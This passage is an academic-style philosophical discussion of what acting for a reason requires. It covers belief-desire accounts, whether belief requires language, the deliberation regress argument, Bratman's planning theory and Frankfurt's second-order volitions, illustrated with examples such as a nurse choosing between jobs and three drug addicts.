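Guidance isn't enough, as an example from Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, shows. Richard wants one of his subordinates to think well of him. He believes that she is very wealthy, and this belief, together with his wish for her good opinion, drives him to do her favours. But he also thinks that wealthy people are above being impressed by favouritism, so his own beliefs imply that the favours defeat his purpose. Richard can't help doing the favours, but unlike the climber, he guides his actions as he performs them. His belief about her wealth is one of the causes of the favours, but it isn't his reason for doing them, because he doesn't see it as supporting them in any way.

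Butterfill argues that it doesn't help to say Richard's belief fails to cause his action in the right way. The right way is whichever one makes the belief's content one of the agent's reasons, and that is what the theory was supposed to explain. The climber's case shows that acting for a reason requires the agent to control the movement. Richard's case shows that the consideration also has to bear on the action *for the agent*, and philosophers disagree about what that involves.

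### Treating a consideration as a reason

The least demanding answer requires only that the belief and desire cause the action without a breakdown like the climber's or Richard's. Critics object that people can want things in which they see no good. Suppose the smoker lights a cigarette that she wants but doesn't expect to enjoy, and she can think of nothing in its favour, not even relief. She has a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, so on this account she acts for a reason. Velleman would say that she acts only from a motive. In his view, Davidson confused being moved by a desire and belief with being influenced by a justification.

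Davidson later held that to desire something just is to see it as desirable. Schlosser finds this unconvincing as an account of ordinary desire, since most people have had desires that go against their own evaluations. He also points out that desires are seldom among the reasons people consider. In his example, Mona is thinking about a weekend in Paris. She gives weight to the exhibition at the Louvre and to the fact that she has never been to the city, not to her wish to go. A defender of the standard theory can fairly answer that her desire explains why the exhibition attracts her, even though she does not give weight to the desire itself. But a defender who answers this way concedes that Mona's reasons are the things she takes to count in favour of going.

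Velleman's own definition requires the agent to respond to a consideration *as if* it justified the action. This excludes the late-night cigarette and doesn't obviously require a judgement about justification. Velleman explains this response by saying that agents want to know what they are doing, under a description that makes sense of it. On his account, a consideration counts in favour of an action if it would help the agent understand why he was doing it. For example, a man who realises in a shop that he doesn't need new shoes will find his shopping harder to understand, so the thought counts as a reason against buying them. If this is right, only a creature with some interest in understanding itself can act for reasons. Someone who accepts the definition but rejects this explanation could hold that creatures without that interest can also act for reasons.

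The most demanding account requires the agent to judge that the consideration justifies the action. Schlosser objects persuasively to several versions of this view. If the judgement must be a conscious thought at the time, then very few people act for reasons, because we hardly ever think about whether our reasons justify our actions. A woman who jumps into a river to save a child thinks that the child will drown, not that this fact justifies jumping. Requiring the agent to have reflected on the matter earlier and reached a considered belief would exclude people in new situations, as well as children who have learned by imitation what counts as a reason. A mere readiness to agree, if asked, that the consideration justifies the action is too weak a requirement. Schlosser imagines George, whose upbringing has left him ready to assent to racist claims, although he rejects them whenever he reflects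 and may never act in the light of them.

Schlosser's own proposal uses Anscombe's question "Why?". A person takes a consideration as a reason for an action, in her practical reasoning, if and only if:

1. she takes the consideration to be true;
2. taking it to be true disposes her to do the action;
3. she is aware that it so disposes her;
4. she is disposed to offer it as a reason when people discuss or justify what they do; and
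5. her disposition to offer it causes, in the right way, her being disposed to act.

The woman by the river can satisfy all five conditions without thinking about reasons. George as first described fails the fourth, since he would not offer the racist claims in defence of anything he did. Schlosser deals with the phrase "in the right way" in other work, where he requires each link in the causal chain to manifest a disposition that rationalises the next. The fourth condition also matters greatly for the hierarchy. Schlosser allows a discussion to take place in a person's own head, but a creature that can't offer reasons even to itself seems unable to act for one.

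O'Brien's contrast between a cat and a child is a useful test. The cat is stalking a pigeon when it notices a large dog nearby. It finds the dog threatening, feels afraid and retreats. O'Brien supposes that the cat neither judges nor could judge that the dog makes the hunt a mistake. The child is reaching for an apple when her friend protests. She thinks the apple belongs to her friend and that taking it would be wrong, and she leaves it. The table applies the three main accounts to these and the other cases and shows how the boundary differs between them.

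| Case | A belief and a desire cause the act | The agent responds as if the consideration justified it | The agent judges that it justifies the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat retreats from the dog | Yes, if cats have beliefs and desires | Disputed | No |
| The smoker lights a cigarette in which she sees no good | Yes | No | No |
| A woman jumps into a river to save a child | Yes | Yes | Only if she need not make the judgement at the time |
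| The child leaves the apple | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Velleman's definition fits the two middle cases best. The smoker doesn't seem to act in the light of a consideration, whereas the rescuer plainly does. The dispute about the cat is over how much an animal must understand before something can count for or against an action from the animal's own point of view.

### One kind of purposive action or two?

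People often act sensibly without knowing which consideration makes their action sensible. For example, you notice that the last bus is about to leave, and you start running. Butterfill thinks you probably feel only dismay at the thought of missing the bus, and don't think about whether you could reach the stop in time or whether the driver might see you and wait. There are good reasons to run, and you would not run without them, but you aren't aware of them as reasons. He calls such actions "information-based but unreflective" and argues that they differ in kind from actions done for reasons.

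His argument starts from a dispute about explanation. Ashwin buys lilies for Sarah in order to cheer her up. Perhaps this is a good idea because she likes lilies, or perhaps it is a good idea because she appreciates any flowers. What makes one of these facts, and not the other, the reason for which he bought them? Butterfill describes two answers:

- The Mentalist says that Ashwin's state of mind decides it. Sarah's liking lilies is his reason because he acts on a mental state, such as a belief, with that content.
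- The Teleologist says that the function of the action decides it. Sarah's liking lilies is his reason because actions like this one normally achieve their purpose on condition that the recipient likes lilies.

A Teleologist and a Mentalist may agree about every actual case and still disagree about what explains what. A Teleologist can define Ashwin's belief by the condition under which the action normally succeeds, but that definition would be circular for a Mentalist, who has already used the belief to settle what Ashwin's reason is.

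Philosophers usually treat these as rival theories of all purposive action. Butterfill proposes that each is true of a different kind of purposive action. His counterexample to the Mentalist's theory as a general account comes from experiments on rats, which act purposively but can't think about reasons. His counterexample to the Teleologist's is Tom, who wants to impress his passenger, Ayesha, and overtakes recklessly even though he knows that bad driving won't impress her. Tom's action is purposive, unlike the movements of a man in a frenzy, and irrational, unlike the same manoeuvre by someone who mistakenly thinks it will impress her. According to Butterfill, the Teleologist can't describe Tom's action, because the normal conditions for an action's success always favour the action, while the consideration that makes Tom irrational, that Ayesha won't be impressed, counts against it.

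The example is weaker than it needs to be. A Teleologist might reply that showing off has often impressed people in the past, and that this history explains Tom's manoeuvre. On this view, his awareness that it won't work this time explains why we call him irrational, but doesn't control what he does. Butterfill compares Tom's case with the rats', whose behaviour in unusual conditions reveals what controls it in ordinary ones. But in Tom's case, the unusual conditions reveal an action that his awareness fails to control. A better example would be a driver who pulls out to overtake, remembers that Ayesha hates this sort of thing and drops back. That would be stronger evidence that awareness of a reason can change what someone does.

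Some defenders of animal agency give the unreflective cases a higher status. They call an action *reason-considered* if the agent thinks explicitly about her reasons as her own, as when someone making his first cake compares tools for getting the flour down from a high shelf. Spilling coffee or jumping at a noise is *reason-devoid*, and they hesitate to call it action at all. In between are *reason-directed* actions, which are directed by a fitting belief and desire, or by simpler states that play the same role, without such explicit thinking. For example, a man who drives home and can't recall how he got there was not acting by reflex, because he stopped at red lights and avoided pedestrians. They think most of what people do each day is reason-directed, from stirring soup to walking the dog.

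On this view the driver acts for reasons, whereas Butterfill would probably say that much of his drive was merely purposive. The disagreement is to some extent verbal, since both sides accept that the driver pursued an end intelligently without considering why. But he is more plausibly described as acting for reasons than a creature that can *only* act in this way would be. If someone had asked him why he stopped, he could have said at once that the light was red. This ability, which he had all along but did not use, may be what makes the red light his reason. Examples of absent-minded people show that someone can act for a reason without exercising the capacity to consider reasons, but not that a creature without the capacity can do so.

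### Does belief require language?

Davidson thought that such creatures could not act for reasons at all. His argument, in the essay *Rational Animals* (1982), is about belief, and it applies to action because his theory explains action by belief and desire. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Whatever acts for a reason has beliefs.
2. A creature can have one belief only if it has many others. To believe that a cat is up a tree, for instance, it must have a stock of beliefs about cats and trees.
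3. A creature with such a stock of beliefs must be open to surprise, and surprise involves the thought that something one believed was false. So whatever has beliefs has the concept of belief.
4. To have the concept of belief is to grasp the difference between what someone takes to be so and what is so.
5. Only a creature that communicates in language can grasp this difference.

Therefore, whatever acts for a reason has language.

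The conclusion would exclude animals and also complicate the order of the capacities. If acting for a reason required the concept of belief, anything able to act for a reason could already think about its own mental states, which is a large part of reflection. Reflection might then be more a fuller use of an ability that acting for a reason already required than a further step.

The third premise is open to doubt. Davidson's example was of reaching into a pocket for a coin and finding the pocket empty. He took the surprise to include a belief that an earlier belief was false. But a dog that digs for a bone and doesn't find it can stop, sniff about and dig somewhere else. To do this it needs to replace the information that the bone is here with the information that it isn't, which doesn't require a belief about its beliefs. Davidson could insist that only the richer kind of surprise indicates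 belief, but then he would be assuming what the premise is supposed to prove. He was also more tentative about the fifth premise than the rest. He argued that linguistic communication is *enough* for a grasp of the difference between belief and truth, and suggested that it is plausible that nothing else would be.

Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, argues against starting from belief. Even if knowledge requires concepts, she says, it doesn't follow that reasons do. That would seem to follow only if reasons were fundamentally reasons for believing things, and she thinks that if either kind of reason comes first, it is reasons for action. Animals can therefore occupy "islands of practical rationality". An animal on such an island can use different means to the same end, and can make mistakes, within one kind of situation, such as competing for food, but may be unable to use the same information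 elsewhere. This bears most directly on the second premise, since it replaces a wide network of beliefs with a small, local one. A critic may wonder how small an island can be before the animal has only a trained response. Hurley's requirements of flexible means and possible mistakes are meant to distinguish practical rationality from such responses.

Hans-Johann Glock argues in *Can Animals Act for Reasons?* (2009) that reasons are facts, not mental states. The fact that a lion is coming counts in favour of running, and a zebra can run in light of that fact without needing thoughts about beliefs. This view agrees with how people usually give their reasons, as Mona's example showed. It threatens the standard theory less than it may appear to, because that theory can treat reasons as what beliefs are *about*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

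Glock's view has trouble with error. If the zebra runs from a shadow, there is no lion, and so no fact about a lion for it to respond to. The smoker who went out because of a cancelled call is in the same position. Schlosser avoids this problem by saying that people act on what they take to be so, and that for quick responses it is enough if something *seems* to be so. On this amended view, things must be able to seem a certain way to the zebra, perhaps through perception, which is more than a feedback loop requires but much less than Davidson's argument does.

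### Does acting for a reason presuppose pursuing an end?

Acting for a reason presupposes the pursuit of ends only if pursuing ends is necessary for acting for a reason and helps to explain it. The climber example discussed earlier gives part of the explanation. A movement caused by a desire and a belief is done for a reason only if the agent guides it, and purposive behaviour consists in this kind of guidance.

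Velleman's theory reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. He thinks of action as activity that reason regulates, so there must first be some activity to regulate. A motive starts that activity through a process he calls pre-rational. A reason then influences the agent by helping him make sense of what the motive is moving him to do. On this view, the man in the shoe shop must be inclined to buy shoes before his reasons can influence him.

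The standard conception of action seems to reverse this order. It defines action through intentional action, holding that whatever an agent does is either intentional under some description or derives from something intentional. Anscombe and the early Davidson also held that acting intentionally and acting for a reason are the same. So if the smoker's cigarette sets off an alarm she knew nothing about, setting it off counts as her action only because she lit the cigarette for a reason. Acting for a reason would then explain all other action, and purposive behaviour could not be its foundation.

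One reply is that the conception describes a single central kind of action. Setting off the alarm does depend on lighting the cigarette, but a spider's walk doesn't derive from anything the spider does for a reason. So either the definition implies that the spider doesn't act, or it doesn't apply to the spider. The modest reading of the standard theory avoids this choice because it allows for more basic kinds of agency. Read in the same way, the conception explains how an agent's unintentional actions depend on her intentional ones, and her ability to act intentionally may still depend on a simpler ability to pursue ends.

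Velleman, a prominent defender of starting at the top, gives a reason for doing so that doesn't require any reversal. He thinks the concept of action has no strict definition. On his view, paradigm cases fix its range, and other behaviour counts as action if it is close enough to them, so it makes sense to study the paradigms first. But this concerns the order in which we come to understand the concept, like Aristotle's third sense of priority, in which one thing comes earlier in an exposition. It leaves open which capacities depend on which others.

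Keeping a promise and omitting to do something are possible cases of acting for a reason without pursuing an end. Someone who keeps a promise may look to the past for her reason and want nothing further from keeping it, but she still has the end of doing what she promised, and she will find another way to do it if the first fails. Omissions are a little harder, because if the smoker lets her phone ring because she doesn't want to talk, she makes no movement that she could correct. But she would object if a colleague reached over to answer it, so she is keeping to a course and is ready to defend it. Even if these people had no end in acting as they do, they would still be able to pursue ends, and the claim is about capacities.

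Expressive acts are harder still. In an example that O'Brien takes from Rosalind Hursthouse, a woman scratches out the eyes in a photograph of a rival. She doesn't believe that this will hurt the rival or bring about anything else she wants. Hursthouse held that people do such things intentionally but not for a reason, simply because they are in the grip of an emotion. If so, Anscombe and the early Davidson were wrong to identify acting intentionally with acting for a reason. A defender of the standard theory can credit the woman with a desire to scratch out the eyes and a belief that this is how to do it. But this tells us very little about why it had to be the eyes, since we could give the same kind of explanation if she had scratched the corner of the frame.

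The example is less troublesome for the claim that acting for a reason presupposes pursuing an end. O'Brien says that the woman acts purposefully without having a purpose in mind, and that purposeful behaviour typically follows a course that some events would disrupt and others would carry forward. If the key slips, the woman tries again. If someone takes the photograph away, she grabs it back, and once the eyes are gone she stops. If Hursthouse is right that the woman has no reason, she pursues an end without acting for a reason, as a spider does. If she does have a reason, and would say, "Because of what she did to me," then she both acts for a reason and pursues an end, even though the end is only a photograph without eyes.

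## Deliberation, and whether acting for reasons depends on it

A woman who sees a child drowning can jump into the river for a reason without first asking herself whether to jump. A nurse who must choose between two job offers by Friday will probably deliberate, asking herself which to accept, perhaps over several evenings. If acting for a reason always required deliberation, then either the woman by the river deliberated too, perhaps so quickly that she didn't notice, or she did not jump for a reason.

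### A choice between two jobs

The nurse has offers from a hospital and a school. On Monday she thinks about the pay, which is much better at the hospital, and the journey, which is a little shorter to the school. She leans towards the hospital. On Wednesday she pictures an ordinary week in each job and remembers how badly she slept when she last worked nights. The school has no night shifts, and she starts to lean towards it. On Thursday she decides to accept the school's offer.

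*Deciding as Intentional Action* (Shepherd 2014) describes a model by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that fits this case. At any moment a person has a set of motivating reasons, which are propositions that, when true of an option, can affect how much she prefers it. How she weighs these reasons determines how she ranks the options, and so what she would choose. The invented figures below show how her ranking can change. They assume that weights add up, which the model does not require.

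| Consideration | Hospital | School |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 4 | 1 |
| Journey | 1 | 2 |
| **Total on Monday** | **5** | **3** |
| Sleep | 0 | 3 |
| **Total on Wednesday** | **5** | **6** |

Neither job has changed since Monday, and the nurse gives pay and the journey the same weight as before. She has reversed her preference because she thought of a further consideration. Deliberation is therefore more than looking up which option one already prefers.

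The totals don't settle what to do, however. Hambly, in *Practical Deliberation is Normative*, holds that people settle that by making a decision, which means forming an intention. On Wednesday night the nurse may believe that she ought to take the school job and still not have decided to take it. She could even be tempted by the salary and accept the hospital's offer against her own judgement. And if the totals had been equal, she could simply have picked a job, unlike the donkey in the story associated with Jean Buridan, which starves between two identical bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. So a judgement about what she ought to do is neither necessary nor sufficient for a decision.

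### Other ways of making up one's mind

Hambly defines deliberation as a conscious, voluntary activity that aims at making up one's mind. The nurse would not have deliberated if she had seen the hospital's salary and signed the contract in a burst of excitement. She might have had a reason for signing, but she would not have weighed it against anything. She also does not deliberate when she drives her usual route to work out of habit.

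A person can also make a decision without weighing anything. Shepherd recalls a 1987 basketball final in which Magic Johnson had an open shot with six seconds left but was rather far from the basket. Johnson decided not to shoot and took a closer shot four seconds later. He may have considered the alternatives very fast, or he may equally have seen that it was too early and held on to the ball, but he made a decision either way. Someone who meditates in the hope that an answer will come to her is trying to settle the question, but she isn't deliberating, because she brings no considerations to bear on it.

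It is harder to distinguish deliberation from a process inside the agent that works out the best option. When the nurse walks down a rocky path, something in her brain selects each foothold, perhaps by comparing the effort and risk of several. This process might weigh more factors than she did when she chose a job, and weigh them better. But *she* does not ask herself where to step or compare the footholds. Usually she just finds that her foot has landed somewhere sensible.

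Shepherd, drawing on work by Elisabeth Camp, says that a deliberator must be able to combine ideas in new ways, as the nurse does when she imagines herself in a job she has never had. The deliberator must also be able to do this without a prompt from her surroundings. These abilities are not enough for deliberation, because if a random trigger called up the ideas and they combined by chance association, the result would be mind-wandering. The nurse's thinking has a goal, and when she catches herself planning her leaving party, she returns to the two offers.

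The question the nurse returns to is also different from the question of what she will do. A friend who knows her weakness for money might be 80% confident that she will take the hospital job. If the nurse treated this prediction as settling the matter, she would be treating the choice as if it were not up to her. Hambly also separates deliberation from means-end reasoning, which starts from a chosen end and looks for a way to reach it, as when someone works out which bus goes to the school. In choosing between the jobs, the nurse has to decide between competing ends.

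### Weighing considerations as reasons

Hambly argues that nobody can deliberate without normative concepts, such as the concept of a reason or of what one ought to do. Matthew Silverstein disagrees, because he thinks a person can weigh considerations and reach a decision without thinking of them as reasons. In reply, Hambly imagines someone who lists everything that bears on whether she *ought* to eat at a certain restaurant. If she then tries to list anything else that bears on whether *to* eat there, Hambly argues, she will find nothing to add.

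This shows that the two questions draw on the same considerations, but not that everyone who asks the second must have the concepts used in the first. Hambly has a better argument. A person can't settle whether to go to law school by considering what Napoleon would do in her place, because she doesn't see the answer as relevant. Anyone who thinks deliberation can do without normative concepts must explain what makes some answers relevant without saying that they give her a reason to go.

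Hambly goes further and suggests that deliberators must be able to step back from their desires and evaluate them. Deliberation would then depend on at least some reflection, which people usually rank above deliberation. The nurse's choice doesn't obviously require this, since she can weigh pay against sleep without asking whether she should care so much about money.

### The regress argument

In 2012 the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argued that acting for a reason cannot always depend on deliberation. Suppose that it did:

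1. A person acts for a reason only if she has first deliberated about whether to act in that way.
2. Deliberating is itself something people do for reasons.
3. So before she deliberates, she must deliberate about whether to deliberate, and before that she must deliberate about whether to do *that*, without end.

If each deliberation took at least a second, no one could have lived long enough to act for a reason. Even if the deliberations took 60 seconds, 30 seconds, 15 seconds and so on, and so all fit into two minutes, there would still be infinitely many of them, about ever more convoluted questions. Since people do act for reasons, and do deliberate for reasons, Arpaly and Schroeder reject the first claim.

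Gilbert Ryle had used an argument of the same form in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the idea that people act intelligently only if they first consider what to do and then put the result into practice. Considering what to do can itself be intelligent or stupid. If it too needed earlier consideration to be intelligent, no one could ever begin.

The regress shows only that *some* acting for reasons needs no prior deliberation. An opponent could exempt deliberation itself and keep the requirement for everything else. Arpaly and Schroeder answer that deliberating is a typical case of acting for reasons, so if it needs no prior deliberation, there is no reason to think other actions do. They conclude that the processes that let us respond to reasons without deliberating are at work everywhere, and that deliberation is a valuable tool that relies on those same processes. Ordinary examples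 support their view more directly than the regress does. Someone who enters a dark room turns on the light in order to see, without first deliberating about whether to do so.

Arpaly and Schroeder repeated the argument in a later book, *In Praise of Desire*. Its reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sees some merit in the argument but finds it "somewhat inconclusive", because opponents have several defences left. They can deny that we deliberate for reasons, or weaken the requirement.

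### Is deliberating something we do?

Adding up a bill in one's head is a mental action, while having a tune come into one's head is not. The case for counting deliberation as an action is that it behaves like other actions. Atheist Ethicist's *Deliberation* (2018), a blogger's summary of Arpaly and Schroeder's chapter, says they observe that people can choose whether to deliberate, that alcohol makes them worse at it, and that an employer can order them to do it. Alcohol's effect is weak evidence, since alcohol also impairs digestion, which is not an action. The other two observations are more persuasive, because people cannot digest on command.

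Galen Strawson, the best-known sceptic, holds that thoughts mostly just occur to us, and that our part is largely confined to setting our minds to a topic. Shepherd quotes his view that most decisions are a "distinctively rational reflex", which some people experience as action. Strawson is partly right. When the nurse pictured a week in the job, she remembered her sleepless nights without choosing to.

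Alfred Mele answers that people intend to decide what to do. The nurse sits down on Monday intending to settle which job to take, and this intention helps make her eventual decision an intentional action. Shepherd sees a difficulty with this answer. An intention normally guides an action by specifying what would count as success, as Johnson's intention to make a hook shot did, but an intention to decide *what to do* doesn't specify which decision to make. Shepherd borrows Jenann Ismael's image of trying to follow a path that one's own footprints are making. The nurse can't fix the problem by intending to decide on the school, because by then she might as well intend to take the school job.

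Shepherd's solution appeals to the agent's skill in deliberating and her control of attention. For example, the nurse can ask whether she is exaggerating how badly she slept, and go back to the salary figures if she suspects she has dismissed them too quickly. She exercises this control without having chosen the answer in advance.

The regress argument concerns deliberating, not the moment of decision, so it doesn't need a full solution. Wayne Wu, for instance, thinks that people control their deliberation but that it culminates automatically in a decision, and his view is enough for the argument. Even Strawson's view may be enough. If setting one's mind to a question is an action, people can do it for a reason, as the nurse did because Friday was coming. If acting for a reason always required prior deliberation, she would have had to deliberate before setting her mind to the question.

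If deliberation is an action, it seems to be one that people do for reasons, because deliberators can usually answer the question "Why?". David Barack, in an abstract for the *Agential Capacities in Context* workshop, distinguishes reasons for engaging in an inquiry from reasons for moving from one step of it to the next. The nurse has both kinds. She takes up the question because of the deadline, and she turns from pay to working hours because the salaries are fixed and she has nothing more to learn about them.

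The regress would stop if deliberation were entirely passive, but the requirement would then lose much of its appeal. Philosophers who require deliberation usually want the agent to take an active part in what she does. If thoughts that merely happen to her are enough for that, it is unclear why a belief and a desire could not be enough on their own.

### Recognising a reason

Christine Korsgaard thinks that to act for a reason, an agent must recognise a consideration as a reason and be moved by this recognition. She doesn't mention weighing in this requirement. She uses Thomas Nagel's example of a man conditioned to put a coin in a pencil sharpener whenever he wants a drink. A belief and a desire cause what he does, but he isn't acting rationally. Korsgaard thinks that conditioning him to use a drinks machine instead would make his behaviour correct without making him any more rational.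 To act rationally, he must see for himself how the belief and the desire bear on what to do.

Peter Railton objected that recognition can just happen to a person too. One could condition the man to *recognise* his thirst as a reason for feeding coins to the pencil sharpener, and that recognition would then move him. If conditioning was the original problem, adding recognition doesn't remove it. Requiring him to recognise that his recognition is itself a reason raises the same problem, because this further recognition could also be conditioned.

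Korsgaard saw the threat of a regress and appealed to what she calls constitutive principles, which people must follow to be engaged in an activity at all. Propelling oneself through water is such a principle for swimming. Someone who splashes about without getting anywhere can still count as swimming badly, because he is *trying* to move forward. Korsgaard holds that taking the means to one's ends is a constitutive principle of action. If this principle guides the agent when she recognises a consideration as a reason, she seems to need no further reason to follow it, since she follows it in acting at all.

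Andrew McAninch argues that this only relocates the difficulty, and asks what it takes for a principle to guide an agent. If she must recognise the principle as a reason and be moved by that recognition, the regress returns. A similar regress occurs in Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise, where the Tortoise accepts some premises but won't draw the conclusion until Achilles adds a premise that it follows. The Tortoise then demands another premise for that step. If a principle can instead guide her without such recognition, as Korsgaard seems to think, then an agent can be active without recognising what guides her. In that case, McAninch sees no remaining ground for requiring recognition when she acts for an ordinary reason.

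A defender of Korsgaard could accept the difference and say that principles are more basic than reasons. But Korsgaard's argument began with the worry that behaviour might conform to a reason by accident. A person's judgements about what counts as a reason might also conform to a principle by accident, and the defender would have to explain why this is less worrying. McAninch's objection therefore seems sound, at least against the demand for explicit recognition.

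McAninch still keeps part of what Korsgaard wanted by separating acting for a reason from being *answerable* for it. In his example, Robert keeps putting off a medical appointment because he fears bad news, though he tells himself he is too busy. When his spouse points this out, he admits it, rejects the reason and makes the appointment. Frank avoids the doctor out of the same fear and admits it too, but still can't bring himself to go. McAninch holds that both men avoided the doctor for a reason, but only Robert was answerable for it, because only he could either stand by the reason or give it up in a way that changed what he did.

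It is debatable whether fear was Robert's *reason* or only explained his behaviour, as a falling nicotine level can explain why a smoker becomes restless. McAninch's example of Lilith is less open to this doubt. Lilith drops an important project and rushes to the hospital after a friend's accident. She realises how much the friendship matters to her only when the friend asks why she came, and she endorses this reason as soon as she notices it.

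If an agent can act for a reason without first deliberating or explicitly recognising it, the reason must be connected to the action in some other way. Hieronymi (2019), in *Reasoning First*, proposes that reasons bear primarily on questions, and that an agent settles a question and *therein* sets herself to act. In one of her examples, Jae leaves a shop because she thinks it is closing. Jae settles whether to leave, but this need not be a separate act before she sets herself to go, so it need not start a regress. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, Candace Vogler holds that the rationality of an action lies in its structure and not in the thinking that led up to it. When someone fills a kettle in order to make tea, his action is structured as a means to an end, whether or not he thought about it beforehand.

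### Requiring only the ability to deliberate

Acting for a reason might require only the *ability* to deliberate. The woman by the river could meet this requirement, because she could have considered whether she swam well enough to help. The requirement doesn't lead to an endless series of earlier thoughts, since she can have the ability without using it.

Arpaly and Schroeder also object to the claim that people act for reasons *in virtue of* how their actions relate to merely possible deliberation. Suppose the woman jumped for a reason because she could have deliberated and reached the same conclusion. That possible deliberation would also be something she did for reasons, which would have to be explained by a further possible deliberation, and so on. She would not have to deliberate infinitely many times, but the explanation would never reach anything that makes an action one done for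 a reason.

Acting for a reason presupposes the ability to deliberate only if whatever acts for a reason is *necessarily* able to deliberate and this ability *explains* its acting for a reason. The argument counts against the second condition, though it doesn't refute the first. At most, the ability would accompany acting for a reason without explaining it, much as the set containing Socrates exists whenever he does but doesn't explain his existence.

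### What plans add

The nurse will accept the school job on Thursday but won't start until September. Her intention has to last through the summer, and it will affect much of what she thinks about until then. Michael Bratman made this role of intentions central in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He argued that intentions are not just combinations of desires and beliefs. The nurse can want both the hospital's salary and the school's hours, but she can't sensibly *intend* to take both full-time jobs.

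On Bratman's account, intentions are parts of larger plans, which people usually leave incomplete and fill in as they go. They affect later deliberation in several ways:

- **Settling the question.** The nurse doesn't weigh the offers again each morning. She may reopen the matter if the school announces that it is closing, but not merely because it rains on the way there.
- **Raising new questions.** She must now decide when to give notice and how to get to work, because her plan will fail if she never settles the means.
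- **Excluding options.** If someone offers her three months' work abroad from October, she need not compare it with everything else she might do that autumn. It doesn't fit her plan.

This saves effort and lets other people rely on her, but it raises a puzzle about whether intending to do something gives one an additional reason to do it. If it did, people could make a foolish choice more reasonable simply by making it, and a man who decided to murder his uncle would gain some justification for buying poison. But if intentions made no difference to deliberation, there would be little point in forming them early. Bratman's solution is that an intention provides a framework that determines which options are worth weighing, and isn't itself weighed alongside pay and sleep.

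Intentions may be less stable than this suggests. Frederik Junker, in another of the workshop's abstracts, describes someone whose commitment to a career weakens over the years as disappointments become more prominent in memory, even though they never reconsider it. He argues that memory revises plans gradually and without deliberation, though he doesn't deny that deliberation revises them too, particularly when the stakes are high.

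An agent can have the capacity to deliberate or to plan without having the other, even though deliberation ends in an intention and plans consist of intentions. A man whose memory lasts only a few minutes could deliberate about lunch, weighing soup against salad, then choose the soup and eat it. But he couldn't plan for next week, because he would forget what he had decided. Someone else might form intentions for the future as soon as a single consideration strikes her, and be good at working out the means, but be unable to weigh one consideration against another. She could still make plans, though they would be poor.

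If both cases are coherent, planning and deliberation are separate capacities and neither presupposes the other, so they belong on parallel branches of the hierarchy. In ordinary adults the two support each other closely, since deliberation gives plans well-considered ends and plans keep the number of questions to deliberate about manageable. Bratman later used one kind of plan, a policy about which desires to treat as reasons, in his account of self-government.

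### What deliberating requires

Deliberating requires the capacity to act for reasons. Deliberation is active thinking in which the agent turns to one consideration because it bears on her question and sets another aside because it doesn't. A creature that could do nothing in the light of a consideration could not direct its thinking like this. The capacity also helps to explain what deliberation is, because weighing considerations matters to a decision only if they can move the agent to decide. Someone who deliberates but whose decisions never affect her body still has this capacity, since she can direct her thoughts and form intentions for reasons.

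Strawson's view doesn't provide a counterexample, which would have to be someone who deliberates but can't act for reasons. If all our apparent weighing were a series of thoughts that merely occur to us, nobody would deliberate in the active sense.

The order is strict only if something could act for reasons and be *unable* to deliberate. The regress argument doesn't establish this, because the people in its examples could all have deliberated if they had wanted to. A better case is a small child who can keep only one consideration in mind at a time. She pulls her hand back from a stove because it is hot, and says so when her father asks why. She can't yet weigh the heat against a reason to touch the stove.

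A young child who pulls her hand away from a stove because she thinks it is hot seems to act for a reason, though she can't yet deliberate. She can give the heat as her reason, and her response depends on what she thinks is true. If her father tells her that he has turned the stove off and it is now cold, she puts her hand back. One could object that the heat is a reason for her only if something else could outweigh it, and is otherwise just a trigger. But her response can change without any weighing, because the thought that the stove is cold replaces the thought that it is hot.

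## Reflection on one's own motives

The nurse who chose the school job over the hospital job thought about pay, travel and sleep, which were features of the jobs and of the life she would lead in them. She would have been thinking about one of her own attitudes if she had also noticed how strongly the salary attracted her, remembered that her parents judged people by what they earned, and asked whether she wanted this attraction to influence her. People call both kinds of thinking reflection in everyday speech, but in the hierarchy of capacities the word covers only the assessment of one's own motives or reasons.

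People often take account of a desire without assessing it. Before a long meeting, a smoker may expect her craving to distract her and decide to smoke first. She is treating the craving as a fact to plan around. She begins to reflect on it if she asks whether such a craving should decide how she spends her morning. Similarly, an animal that can monitor its own uncertainty is keeping track of a mental state, but it is not yet assessing a motive.

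### Frankfurt's addicts

Most discussion of the subject uses terms that Harry Frankfurt introduced in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004) distinguishes two forms of second-order desire, merely wanting to have a certain desire and wanting that desire to be one's will, which in Frankfurt's usage means the desire that actually moves a person to act. Frankfurt called the second form a *second-order volition*.

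Lecture notes from MIT illustrate the difference between a second-order desire and a second-order volition. Someone might want to feel a desire to give away all his money but think it would be terrible if he gave it away. He has a second-order desire but no second-order volition, because he doesn't want the desire to move him to act.

Frankfurt held that second-order volitions are essential to being a person. He called a creature without any a *wanton*, and thought that animals and young children are wantons. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* quotes him as saying that the essential thing about a wanton is that "he does not care about his will". The MIT notes object that this use of "person" seems stipulative, since an adult who had no second-order volitions would surely still be a person. That is a fair point about the word, but agents with second-order volitions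 still differ from agents without them.

Frankfurt explained the difference with three drug addicts. All of them take the drug because they crave it.

| Addict | What he wants his will to be | Does his will match? |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | The desire to stay off the drug | No |
| Wanton | He has no preference | There is nothing for it to match |
| Willing | The craving | Yes, but only by coincidence |

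The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to stay off it. He sides with the desire to stay off it and struggles, but takes the drug anyway. His case shows that someone can have a second-order volition without being able to make it effective. So a creature that repeatedly gives in to a desire may still be able to reflect on it.

The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires as the unwilling addict, but he has no preference about which one he acts on, so whatever he does is neither a victory nor a defeat for him. Inner conflict is therefore not evidence of reflection. A dog that hesitates to take meat from a stranger has two competing impulses, but it need not want either one to prevail.

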